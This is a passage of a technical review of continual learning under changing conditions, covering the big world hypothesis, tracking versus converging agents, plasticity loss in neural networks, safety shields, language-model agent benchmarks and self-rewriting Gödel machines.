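All this assumes that the agent has enough memory to store the table. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) assume the opposite in their big world hypothesis. In a summary of an earlier talk by Javed, Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, describes the hypothesis as the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which cannot represent the best policy or its value function. According to *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), such a world appears complex and non-stationary to the agent.

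In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" that deep networks will keep converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. Both could be true, because networks could converge on a model that is still too coarse for many decisions.

Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, gives a small example of how a fixed world can appear to change. An agent wanders at random around twenty positions, ten of them black and ten white. Now and then it looks at the colour of its position, and it has to predict what it will see. It can't sense where it is, and its memory holds a single number w, from which it calculates the probability of black as 1/(1 + e^(−w)). After each look it adjusts w by

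α × (1 if it saw black, otherwise 0, minus the predicted probability)

where α is the step size. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the colour it then saw.

The best fixed prediction is 50%, because half the positions are black, and its loss is 0.69. An agent that keeps adjusting w can do much better, because after seeing black it is probably still in the black region:

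| Share of steps on which the agent looks | Best step size | Mean loss | Typical probability given to the right colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Any, with a fixed prediction | none | 0.69 | 50% |

Very large step sizes do worse than the fixed prediction, because the agent becomes overconfident and needs many looks to change its prediction after crossing into the other region. When the agent looks on only 20% of steps, letting w fade towards zero between looks also helps, since an old sighting is weaker evidence about the present.

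The colours and the rules of movement never change, so an agent that could sense its position and store twenty predictions would learn them once and then always predict correctly. The target changes only for an agent too small to store the whole solution.

### Tracking within a game of Go

The same effect appears in the Go experiment by Sutton and colleagues, which Koop describes in detail. Two programs played each other on a 5 × 5 board. Both judged a position by adding up learned weights for local patterns of stones. The converging program learned one set of weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept it fixed. The tracking program started each game with no knowledge and, before every move, played 10,000 games against itself from the current position.

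Some patterns are good in general but bad in a particular game. A stone in the centre is usually valuable, and the converging program gives it a high weight. Koop shows a position in which Black loses by playing in the centre and wins by playing near a corner, where the move makes a group of stones impossible to capture. The tracking program learns this because it practises from that position.

| Largest pattern | Number of patterns | Games won by the tracking program | Computing time per game, tracking and converging |
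|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 75 | 62.5% | 3.5 and 10.1 minutes |
| 2 × 2 | 1,371 | 80.5% | 5.7 and 13.8 minutes |
| 3 × 3 | 178,518 | 86.5% | 9.1 and 22.2 minutes |

The advantage of tracking grew as the programs got larger, though one might expect it to shrink. Koop suggests that with only the smallest patterns, even the tracking program couldn't make enough distinctions to find the best moves. Even the largest version had few patterns compared with the number of possible boards. Black stones, white stones and gaps can fill the 25 points in about 850 billion ways, or nearly five million for each pattern.

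General knowledge still helped in later tests by David Silver, one of the experiment's three authors. He ran programs with long-term weights, short-term weights or both against GnuGo, an open-source Go program, at its weakest setting. The program with only long-term weights won 5% of its games, the one with only short-term weights won 18%, and the one with both won 32%. Later Go programs that beat the best human players also use computing time on the current game, but they use it to search ahead from the current position and keep their networks' weights fixed.

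### When the best agent never settles

Whether an agent is still learning can depend on how one describes it. In Koop's twenty-position world, the tracking agent keeps changing w, so it seems never to stop learning. But one could also say it follows a fixed rule, "predict the colour you saw recently", and that w is only its memory of what it saw.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (David Abel, André Barreto and colleagues, 2023) makes this choice explicit. The paper defines an agent as a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to every possible history. One first picks a "basis", a set of simple agents that count as settled ways of behaving. A learner switches between members of the basis as its history grows. It has stopped learning if, from some point on, it acts like one particular member whatever happens next. A problem is one of continual reinforcement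 learning if none of the best agents it allows ever stops learning.

If the basis contains only fixed predictions, Koop's problem is continual, because every agent that settles on one prediction does worse than the tracking agent. If the basis also contains rules that use the last colour seen and the time since then, the best agent can settle on such a rule at once, so the problem isn't continual. Whether the problem is continual also depends on which agents it allows. If it allows agents that can sense their position and store twenty predictions, the best one soon settles even when the basis contains only fixed predictions.

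### An agent inside its world

If more capacity can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one, the big world hypothesis might apply only to today's small agents. Researchers have often limited an agent's capacity by hand, for example by restricting its memory or computing time. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such restrictions can be arbitrary and hinder making agents larger, which has been a major source of progress. They instead derive the limit from the fact that an agent is part of its world.

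Their worlds resemble the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. The game is an endless grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite this simple rule, patterns in the grid can carry out any computation that a computer can. An agent in such a world is a finite patch of cells that works as an automaton, receiving inputs across its boundary, updating its internal state and producing outputs.

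A finite patch has a finite number of internal states. With 20 memory cells that can each be one of two colours, it has 2^20 states, or about a million, and without new input it must start repeating itself within that many steps. The rest of the world has no such bound, so there are always behaviours that the agent can't produce. Lewandowski and colleagues also point out that the agent can't observe parts of the world that are too small for its inputs, and that one step of its computation may take many of the world's steps. An agent that needs a hundred of the world's steps to update itself once is always behind on anything that changes faster.

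The limit holds for an agent of any size, but it needn't matter. A patch of cells that works as a thermostat may do its job perfectly. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* therefore asks for test problems in which an agent's finite capacity always limits it and an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal with both properties, which they call interactivity:

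interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Here K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence, and behaviour means the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because a very short program describes its future. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent that has stored 1,000 random bits and keeps repeating them scores about 1,000, because its future takes about 1,000 bits to describe without knowledge of its past, but very few once the past is known.

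Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach is at most its capacity plus a constant, and at least a fixed fraction of its capacity, minus a constant. An agent can therefore always score higher with more capacity, and no finite capacity is enough to reach a maximum. They also prove that an agent loses interactivity if it stops learning. In the proof for automata, however, any change of internal state counts as learning, so even the agent that plays its 1,000 bits in a loop never stops learning. The researchers call the link between interactivity and adaptability a speculative, philosophical thesis.

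### Testing interactivity

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. One predictor stops learning at the present moment, while a copy continues to learn. Interactivity is the total squared error of the frozen predictor minus that of the learning one. If the errors are 10 and 4, interactivity is 6. An agent whose predictor stops learning has zero interactivity by definition.

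In the test, the agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A policy network turns the last action into the next one, and a linear predictor predicts future actions. At every step, the policy looks ten actions ahead and adjusts itself so that those actions are hard to predict for a frozen version of the predictor but easy for a version that keeps learning. The agent therefore creates its own moving target, because it has to keep producing patterns that are new but learnable.

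Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. Deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, soon had their scores collapse, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which have several layers but leave out the nonlinear functions between them, kept their scores up by producing a slowly changing wave. Wider linear networks scored slightly higher, and deeper ones much higher.

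Extra layers don't enlarge the set of functions that a linear network can represent, because several linear maps in a row amount to a single linear map. According to the researchers, the extra layers let the network change that map more quickly. In this test, then, size helped the agent adapt faster without making its behaviour any richer at a given moment.

The nonlinear networks may have failed for reasons specific to the experiment. They had at most four layers, but looking ten actions ahead makes the training calculation effectively forty layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability could partly explain the difference. They also suspect loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things.

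### What unlimited computation would buy

An agent with unlimited computation would have no recomputation lag and could be larger than its environment. According to *Embedded World-Models* (2018), an essay from the AI alignment research institute MIRI, such an agent could hold an exact model of its environment and think through the consequences of every course of action. If it were unsure about its environment, it could keep every possibility in mind. An agent inside its environment can't do this in any straightforward way, because an exact model of the environment would have to contain an exact model of the agent.

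AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every computable environment that fits its experience and plans for all of them, giving more weight to simpler ones. No computer could run it, but it serves as a standard for what unlimited computation might achieve.

Tor Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask whether any agent, however powerful, eventually does as well as possible in every environment that follows computable, non-random rules. Let V*(h_t) be the highest discounted future reward that any policy could collect after the history h_t of the first t rounds, and V^π(h_t) the reward that the agent's own policy π will collect. The gap between them is the agent's shortfall. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

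V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average shortfall goes to zero:

(1/n) × [sum of V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) for t = 1 to n] → 0 as n → ∞

The weak version allows the agent to make mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

No agent that chooses without randomness can meet the strong version. Suppose slot machine A always pays 0.5 and slot machine B pays nothing. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the weights add up to 1, trying B once lowers the total value by 0.05. The shortfall can go to zero only if the agent eventually stops trying B. Now suppose a second world is identical except that B starts to pay 1 just after the agent's last try of it. The agent sees exactly what it saw in the first world, so however much computation it has, it stays with A and falls short by 0.5 forever.

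An agent can meet the weak version in both worlds if it tries B at ever longer intervals, say in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By round 10,000 it has spent only 1% of its rounds on B, and this share keeps falling. If B improves for good, the agent finds out at the next try. But this delay grows with the agent's age. It can be up to 201 rounds just after round 10,000 and up to 2,001 just after round 1,000,000. If the identity of the better machine keeps changing at a steady rate, the agent can't keep lengthening the intervals and has to keep giving up rounds to explore.

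A fixed schedule also has a weakness, because in a third world B gives a reward of 1 except in the rounds when the agent tries it. More generally, if an agent is computable, an environment can simulate it to predict its next choice and reward only the other one. The agent then gets no reward, although another policy could get 1 in every round. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no computable agent is even weakly optimal in all these environments. An uncomputable agent can be, if later rewards are discounted by a constant factor per round. But if the agent looks further ahead as it ages, so that at age t half the weight falls on rounds after 2t, even an uncomputable agent can't be weakly optimal, because testing a plan that takes as long as the agent has already lived uses up too much of its time.

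Random exploration changes the first result. An agent that tries B with probability 1/t in round t never stops exploring, yet its expected loss from exploring in each round goes to zero. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, described an idealised agent that explores at random and meets the strong version with probability 1, as long as it looks only a bounded distance ahead. This optimality still doesn't guarantee that the agent adapts quickly. In the slot-machine example, an agent that explores at a rate of 1/t has a 50% chance of not noticing by round 20,000 that B improved after round 10,000.

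Exploration can also do lasting damage that neither definition counts. If trying B permanently broke both machines, the agent's shortfall would be zero from then on, because no policy could earn anything after that history. Continuing to explore helps an agent detect changes, but it may eventually lead the agent to take an action that does this kind of damage.

### What more speed and size can relax

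Faster computing reduces recomputation lag more easily than other kinds of lag. Recomputation lag shrinks in proportion to the time per calculation, so the navigation program's routes would be one to two minutes old on a computer ten times as fast. A larger agent can eliminate some apparent movement, as the agent with room for twenty predictions does in Koop's world. It can't eliminate all of it if its surroundings contain other agents of its own size or programs that can work out what it will do.

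A larger model can also be slower. On the same computer, a model that needs twice as many operations per calculation doubles the age of the routes, to between twenty and forty minutes. When the target drifts, a larger model also has to rely on older examples.

Making an agent faster or larger doesn't give it more observations. Khodadadian's lower bound for drifting targets holds for any estimator, whatever its computing time, so a faster agent that sees the same noisy readings is subject to the same bound. The agent also still loses reward when it explores, because it has to try options in the world, however fast it computes. It can run millions of simulations, but they can't show that machine B has started to pay unless the agent already knows it.

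## How neural networks and language-model agents cope with change

Neural networks can fall further behind a moving target than a shortage of evidence or computing time would explain. One way to detect this extra lag is to train a new copy of the network from scratch on the same recent data. The new copy also needs time and evidence, so some of its error may be unavoidable. But any additional error in the old network is a defect of the method, because starting again would remove it.

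In the simple tracker, the equivalent defect would be a step size that shrinks with use. If it shrank from 0.2 to 0.02, the usual lag of 0.5 would grow to 5, even with the target, the evidence and the error floor unchanged.

### Forgetting, loss of plasticity and instability

A network forgets when learning something new changes weights that its older knowledge depended on. A common measure of forgetting is the network's best past accuracy on an old task minus its current accuracy on that task. If it once got 95% right and gets 60% right after learning five more tasks, its forgetting is 35 percentage points. Forgetting only matters if the old conditions return, because the network then has to relearn them and lags in the meantime.

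Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, distinguish two forms of loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things. A network may become unable to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but do worse on unseen examples.

Poor results on a new task don't prove either, because the task may simply be hard. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a separate test. They add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of the network's current outputs, train it for a fixed number of steps to produce the altered outputs, and calculate

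plasticity = (loss before training − loss after training) / loss before training

If the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The network always starts about equally far from the altered outputs, so results from different stages of training are comparable.

"Instability" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that a network fails to retain what it has learned, which is close to forgetting. In reinforcement learning, it can also mean that estimates of future reward grow far too large. A program calculates these estimates partly from its own earlier ones, so one overestimate can lead to larger ones. Researchers usually check for this by tracking the largest estimate. If rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts 99% as much as the one before, no true value can exceed 100, so an estimate of 10,000 must be wrong.

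Protecting old knowledge tends to slow new learning, a conflict called the stability–plasticity trade-off. Part of the trade-off comes from the choice of step size. Smaller steps reduce noise but increase lag, and no design avoids this under the worst kind of drift. But a network can change different weights at different speeds, so a better design can sometimes improve both retention and new learning.

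### Two thousand small tasks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues drew wide attention to loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn, with their 2024 Nature paper *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart a new pair of object types from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tasks didn't get harder, but the network got worse at learning them. An earlier version of the paper reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

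Their remedy, continual backpropagation, aims to restore the variety that a new network's units get from small random weights and lose during ordinary training. The method keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer and regularly replaces a tiny fraction of the least useful units with new random ones. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and the method doesn't replace it for a while so that it has time to become useful.

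With this change, the network kept learning new tasks well throughout the series without more data or a larger size, so the decline was a fixable defect.

### Gradual change does less damage

Most tests of plasticity switch abruptly from one task to the next, and Liu and Mou asked whether the abruptness itself causes the loss of plasticity. In one of their tests, a network memorises random labels for a fixed set of images, then new random labels for the same images. The training accuracy of a four-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits fell from 100% to chance after 50 such tasks.

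To make the label change gradual, the researchers faded each old label out before fading the new one in. With ten classes, a quarter of the way through the change, the label for an image of a "3" is 55% "3" and 5% each of the other digits. Halfway through, it is 10% each digit. In other tests, the researchers replaced a growing share of the old examples with new ones.

The network kept more plasticity when each change was split into smaller steps. With abrupt changes, accuracy had dropped sharply after 20 tasks, and splitting each change into two steps only partly reduced the drop. With 50 steps per change, accuracy stayed almost perfect. Similarly, a small language model that learned one cipher after another performed much worse after 12 abrupt changes but remained stable with 50 steps per change. Random labels are an extreme case, though. When the tasks differed only in how the pixels were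 shuffled, so that the network could reuse some of what it had learned, abrupt changes reduced accuracy by only about 10 points over 100 tasks.

Liu and Mou explain this by comparing the loss to a landscape in which the network sits at the bottom of a valley. If the valley shifts slightly, the network is still inside it and can roll down to the new bottom, but if the landscape changes all at once, the network may get stuck in a worse valley. Their proof assumes that the network reaches the bottom after every small shift, so it doesn't cover targets that move again before the network gets there.

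They also suggest blending tasks in this way when the real change is abrupt, as when a robot moves to a new environment. This protects plasticity but adds lag, because the network spends part of its training on a mixture that no longer exists. The lag is a problem for the robot, which needs to work in its new surroundings straight away.

Other remedies avoid that drawback but don't work everywhere. A penalty on large weights kept an 18-layer image network at almost perfect training accuracy, but the four-layer network collapsed as fast with the penalty as without it. Restarting inactive units helped somewhat with images and much less with language. The loss was repairable in all these tests, but the remedy that worked depended on the network.

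### When holding on works better

If gradual change does little damage to plasticity, remedies that restore it may be unnecessary or even harmful. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, tested this on simulated bodies that learn to walk or run while their mass drifts. The mass changed every ten episodes, following a noisy wave, and the agent didn't know the current mass. In a second test, an agent moved through four rooms with a slippery floor, where chance sometimes replaced its chosen action with another, at a rate that also drifted.

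They compared two ways of restoring plasticity with two ways of preserving old knowledge. To restore plasticity, they reinitialised the network's last layer halfway through training or, with the simulated bodies, used continual backpropagation. To preserve knowledge, they used elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to weights that mattered earlier, or synaptic consolidation, which links fast-changing weights to slower copies. The methods that preserve knowledge did better in both tests, and synaptic consolidation did best.

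Synaptic consolidation links each weight that the program uses and trains to a chain of slower copies. These linked variables behave like water tanks joined by pipes, with each later tank larger and its pipe narrower. Suppose training raises a weight from 0 to 1 while its first copy is still at 0. If the pipe moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the copy, and the copy's tank is ten times as large, the weight falls to 0.9 and the copy rises to 0.01. A brief change therefore fades, but a lasting one gradually spreads to the slower copies. Six or nine linked variables worked better than three.

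The program can also consolidate its successor features instead of its estimates of total reward. Successor features predict how much of each feature of the environment the program will meet. Consolidating them worked best when the mass changed moderately or severely, though the reward estimates were the better choice when it changed little. Chua and colleagues also gave the other methods larger networks, but these still didn't match consolidated successor features, so the extra weights alone can't explain the gain.

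They conclude that instability, in the sense of poor retention, is the main bottleneck under gradual change. The experiments support this for drift that stays within a range. The noisy wave keeps bringing back similar masses, so old knowledge becomes useful again. They also tried a wave that doesn't repeat exactly and a random process, but the random process tends to return to its average. In the four rooms, the rewards swapped between two boxes and later swapped back, which favours retention even more. A body that only got heavier would better test whether retention helps when old conditions don't return.

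The experiments also don't show how much plasticity the networks lost, because Chua and colleagues judged adaptation by performance and didn't measure plasticity directly. A reset may restore plasticity but still lower the score by erasing useful knowledge.

### Noise without drift

Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity in tasks where the environment is noisy but its rules never change. They trained a program for a million steps on each of three simulated bodies, a two-legged walker, a four-legged runner and a humanoid, and added random errors to what the program observed or to the actions it took. They tried resetting all the program's networks every 200,000 steps, using layer normalisation (which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range), doing both, and doing neither.

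Plasticity can fall even here, because a reinforcement-learning program's data change as its behaviour improves. Most of the loss came early in training, when behaviour was still far from its best. On the four-legged runner, observation noise made severe loss more common, and most runs that did no better than random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity. On the easier walker, noise left networks more plastic on average, perhaps because it kept them from settling too soon on a simple way of moving.

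Resets improved the final scores on the two harder tasks but not on the walker. Averaged over all three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with observation noise, though on the humanoid all four versions finished with about the same score under the heaviest noise. Adding layer normalisation to the resets worsened the results at every noise level.

The worst case was the runner trained with heavy observation noise and no remedy. Its estimates of future reward diverged, and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp consider such instability a more serious danger in noisy environments than a gradual loss of plasticity. Resets prevented it, so this defect can also be repaired. Some of the remaining performance loss can't be, because a program that gets noisy readings of its own body has less information to act on.

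These results and those of Chua and colleagues, who found resets inferior to consolidation, can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Bordne and Biedenkapp compared resets with layer normalisation and with no remedy, but not with consolidation. They also reset whole networks repeatedly, while Chua and colleagues reset one layer once, and the two studies used different learning algorithms. Both teams blame "instability", but Chua and colleagues mean the loss of old knowledge, while Bordne and Biedenkapp mean runaway estimates. To settle the matter, someone would have to run resets and consolidation on the same drifting, noisy task and measure plasticity, retention and the size of the estimates.

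The comparison with Liu and Mou is clearer. A slowly changing environment protects plasticity if the network's training data also change slowly. In reinforcement learning, the data can change quickly even when the environment doesn't, because the program's own behaviour affects them.

### Adjustment speed as a safety constraint

If an agent can't adapt in time, it can at least be more careful until it has. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, defines adjustment speed as a learning system's ability to adapt safely to a forecast change. His method compares how much adaptation a change will require with how much the system has managed before:

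1. A network summarises recent experience as a point in an abstract space, which stands for current conditions, such as the density of traffic.
2. A second network forecasts where that point will be a short time ahead. The distance A between the two points is the adaptation required.
3. Earlier runs show after which distances the agent got its rate of safety violations back below a set level in time. A cautious value from these distances is the capacity C.
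4. If the ratio ρ = A/C is above 1, the method lowers the highest predicted risk it allows for an action from τ to τ − λ(ρ − 1), where λ sets how strict it is.

Suppose C = 2 and A = 3, so ρ is 1.5. If the normal risk limit is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, the limit drops to 0.3. An action with a predicted risk of 0.4 would normally be allowed, but now a "shield" replaces it with a safer one. The method can also subtract a penalty for risky actions from the reward during training. It constrains what the agent does without requiring it to learn faster.

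Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car that merges onto a motorway while traffic conditions switch at random. Each version had ten runs of 20,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of steps with a safety violation:

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90 | 8.40 | 6.98 |
| Penalty only | 5.60 | 4.15 | 5.98 |
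| Shield only | 5.10 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| Penalty and shield | 4.40 | 5.35 | 4.02 |

The safety mechanisms seem to reduce violations, but the experiment reveals little about adjustment speed. Conditions switched on half of all steps, so the "first 1,000 steps after a switch" contain about 500 more switches. Without a safety mechanism, violations were as common long after a switch as just after it, so there is no sign of the burst that the method is meant to prevent. Forecasting is also nearly impossible when conditions change so often and at random. All the versions with a shield used the ratio ρ, so an ordinary shield with a fixed limit might have done as well. Tomashevskiy doesn't report how well the car did its task, so it may have avoided violations by driving too timidly.

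The figures are also inconsistent. In two rows, the worst 1,000 steps contain fewer violations than the average 1,000 steps after a switch. That is impossible, so at least one column can't have been calculated the way he describes.

The idea is sound for systems whose errors can do serious harm. The aim is to accept the lag, whether it comes from a fundamental limit or a defect, and reduce the harm it causes.

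### Hidden rules that change without notice

A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it can't lose plasticity in the sense used so far. It adapts through text, namely the conversation, the results of its actions and any notes it keeps. It lags when it relies on text that is out of date or fails to collect new evidence.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests both. In each of 256 episodes, an agent must repeatedly choose among four actions of increasing strength, for instance in a cybersecurity or healthcare setting. Each case has eight numbers, and the best action depends on only some of them, through a hidden rule. The agent sees 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it may test up to 16 made-up cases and see how well each action would do. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One relevant number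 stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction.

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and 100 means it always chose the best action. The last column is a score out of 100 for how well the agent could say what had changed.

| Model | Score | Made-up cases tested per episode | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
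| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 13 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

In the first batch after the change, the six models that had learned something useful lost an average of 26.9 points. By the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Wang and colleagues say that no model fully recovers, but the test ends only five to seven batches after the change, so a longer test might show a slow recovery.

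Even the first drop is partly avoidable. The card sorter can't discover a new rule without risking an error, but these agents can repeat an old test before each batch without lowering their score, and a different result means the rule has changed. Some agents rarely did this. GPT-6-Luna repeated fewer than one old test per episode after the change, and in 66% of the relevant episodes it described the rule the same way before and after. Each of the better models tended to recognize the change better in episodes where it repeated more tests, although this correlation doesn't prove that the tests were the cause.

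When Wang and colleagues forced the agents to test more cases, the average score fell by 2 points. When they instead kept all past cases and outcomes in view, it rose by 9.4 points. The agents could apparently learn from good evidence but often chose uninformative tests. They also noticed more easily that a new number mattered than that a familiar one had reversed its effect. They missed only the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and caught the reversal but missed part of the replacement in 4.1%.

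Most of the shortfall isn't due to drift. Removing the rule change raised the average score by only 6.2 points, from about 37. The best models scored higher under the same limits on testing, which suggests that the weaker scores reflect fixable flaws in how agents test and revise their ideas. The benchmark doesn't establish the best possible score, so it can't show how close the best models are to a fundamental limit.

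### Environments that change by versions

Real software usually changes in releases, and much of the old version still works in the new one. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains three sets of tasks built around such changes. In the first, an agent does a job in a command-line terminal, then does it again with different file locations, permissions or tools. In the second, it makes a series of changes to a growing program. In the third, it reads a user's long conversation history and answers questions about preferences that shift over time. For example, a hiker avoids the trails after an injury and later takes up gentle walks.

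The table gives averages for eight language models, in percent. Xu and colleagues score both single steps and chains of related steps. A chain of terminal tasks or preference questions counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. For the growing program, the chain score is the share of steps the agent completes before its first failure.

| What changes | Tasks | Single steps | Chains | Single steps with EvoMem | Chains with EvoMem |
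|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal work | 441 | 43.6 | 21.5 | 46.0 | 27.6 |
| Software | 493 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| User preferences | 505 | 47.3 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 43.2 |

The low chain scores look worse than they are. If an agent solved each terminal task with an independent chance of 43.6%, it would complete a chain of five only 1.6% of the time. The observed rate of 21.5% is higher mostly because some jobs are easy in every version and others are hard. The single-step scores don't measure lag by themselves either. Each terminal task comes with instructions for the current version, and nothing changes while the agent works on it, so an agent with no memory of earlier versions could solve it. An agent may also fail simply because the job is difficult.

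Change does cause one kind of failure. Many agents keep only the latest state in memory, which Xu and colleagues call "state collapse". Suppose a company's new release requires a manager's approval for uploads, but the old release doesn't. An agent that overwrites its note about the old release will wrongly apply the new rule to customers who still use it.

The proposed remedy, EvoMem, keeps a history of such changes. Each entry records the old note, the new note, the reason for the change and the supporting evidence, and the agent looks up relevant entries along with its current notes. EvoMem's designers fixed this procedure in advance, so the agent isn't rewriting its own harness. On average, EvoMem adds 1.5 points to single-step scores and nearly 4 to chain scores, though some models do worse with it. On the software tasks, agents broke something that used to work in 6.3% of cases with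 EvoMem, compared with 9.1% without it, averaged over three models.

Overwriting can therefore be repaired, but it is a small part of the problem. In an analysis of the preference questions, the ordinary memory held all the evidence needed for 72.5% of them, but the agent answered only 40.5% correctly. With EvoMem, these figures rose to 74.9% and 42.5%. The agents often had the right information about how the user had changed and still chose the wrong answer.

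## Whether a program that rewrites itself escapes the error floor

Some of these failures occur because a method, such as a memory that overwrites old notes, stays the same while conditions change. A program that can replace its methods might avoid them. It might also escape the error floors of drifting targets, because many of those floors are specific to one update rule. For example, when a target moves steadily, a learner that averages all its observations falls further and further behind. Switching to a constant step size can stop the gap from growing, and fitting a straight line to the observations can then bring the error towards zero.

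A fixed learner can't make these switches. Cutler and colleagues note that each of the three terms in their bound for gradient descent is tight, so a better proof could improve the bound by at most a constant factor. No choice of step size removes the floor either. A learner that has to use gradient descent therefore can't avoid the floor, but a self-modifying program can switch to another rule. That rule may have a floor too, but the program can replace it as well. On this argument, a program that can replace any of its rules has no permanent lag.

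### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine takes this idea as far as it will go. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but does so only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, treat it as the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. It works as follows:

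1. The initial program has two parts that share the computer's time. One part acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method. The other part searches for proofs.
2. A utility function u gives the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Time spent searching for proofs lowers u if it costs the machine rewards.
3. A set of axioms describes the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the utility function and the environment.
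4. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. It gives each one running time in proportion to a probability assigned in advance, and doubles the time in each phase. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets 2 steps in the fourth phase and 4 in the fifth. These programs can add only axioms, valid deductions and recorded facts to a proof.
5. The small programs also write candidate replacements for the machine's software. The search succeeds when it proves, for some candidate and some time t₁ in the near future, that

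u(switch to the candidate at t₁) > u(don't switch at t₁)

6. If t₁ hasn't passed yet, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because the machine compares it with not switching, which includes the option of searching further and adopting something better later. Suppose a candidate would earn 100 units of reward, but further search would soon find one that earns 120, minus 10 for the lost time. Not switching is then worth 110, so the machine can't prove that it should switch. If it can prove that it should, waiting for an alternative isn't worthwhile.

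This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the way the initial program searches. A much better program may exist, but the machine won't switch to it without a proof that the switch is an improvement. Some of these proofs are easy. To justify doubling the speed of a proof-searching subroutine, the machine only has to prove that the speedup will save more time than it takes to install, which it can do without calculating its exact future rewards.

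The machine also has to find its proofs in time. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. It can't work out the best route to the supermarket before then, but it may be able to prove quickly that it should leave now and plan the details later.

### When the axioms go out of date

The axioms have to describe the environment because future rewards depend on it. Schmidhuber allows this description to range from the bare assumption that the environment follows some computable probability distribution to an exact prediction of what it will do. The machine can also record its current inputs as facts and use them in proofs, so it can learn things that the axioms leave open.

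Schmidhuber doesn't discuss axioms that become false, but in his design such an axiom could make the error keep growing. Suppose the machine has an axiom that the target will always move exactly 0.1 per step. From a known starting position, the machine can prove that it should stop observing the target, add 0.1 to its estimate at every step, and delete its proof searcher to save time. Schmidhuber expects a machine to delete the searcher if endlessly repeating one simple action earns the most reward. If the target then stops, the estimate is 1 away after ten steps and 10 away after a hundred. The simple tracker, with a step size of 0.2, would have been 0.5 behind when the target stopped and would then catch up.

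If the machine kept observing, its record of where the target is would contradict its axiom about where the target must be. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove that any rewrite is useful, including a disastrous one. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes consistent axioms, so it would no longer apply. He points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because an event with a 99% chance of happening may still not happen. The machine may also change its axioms, but only after proving from the old ones that the change is useful.

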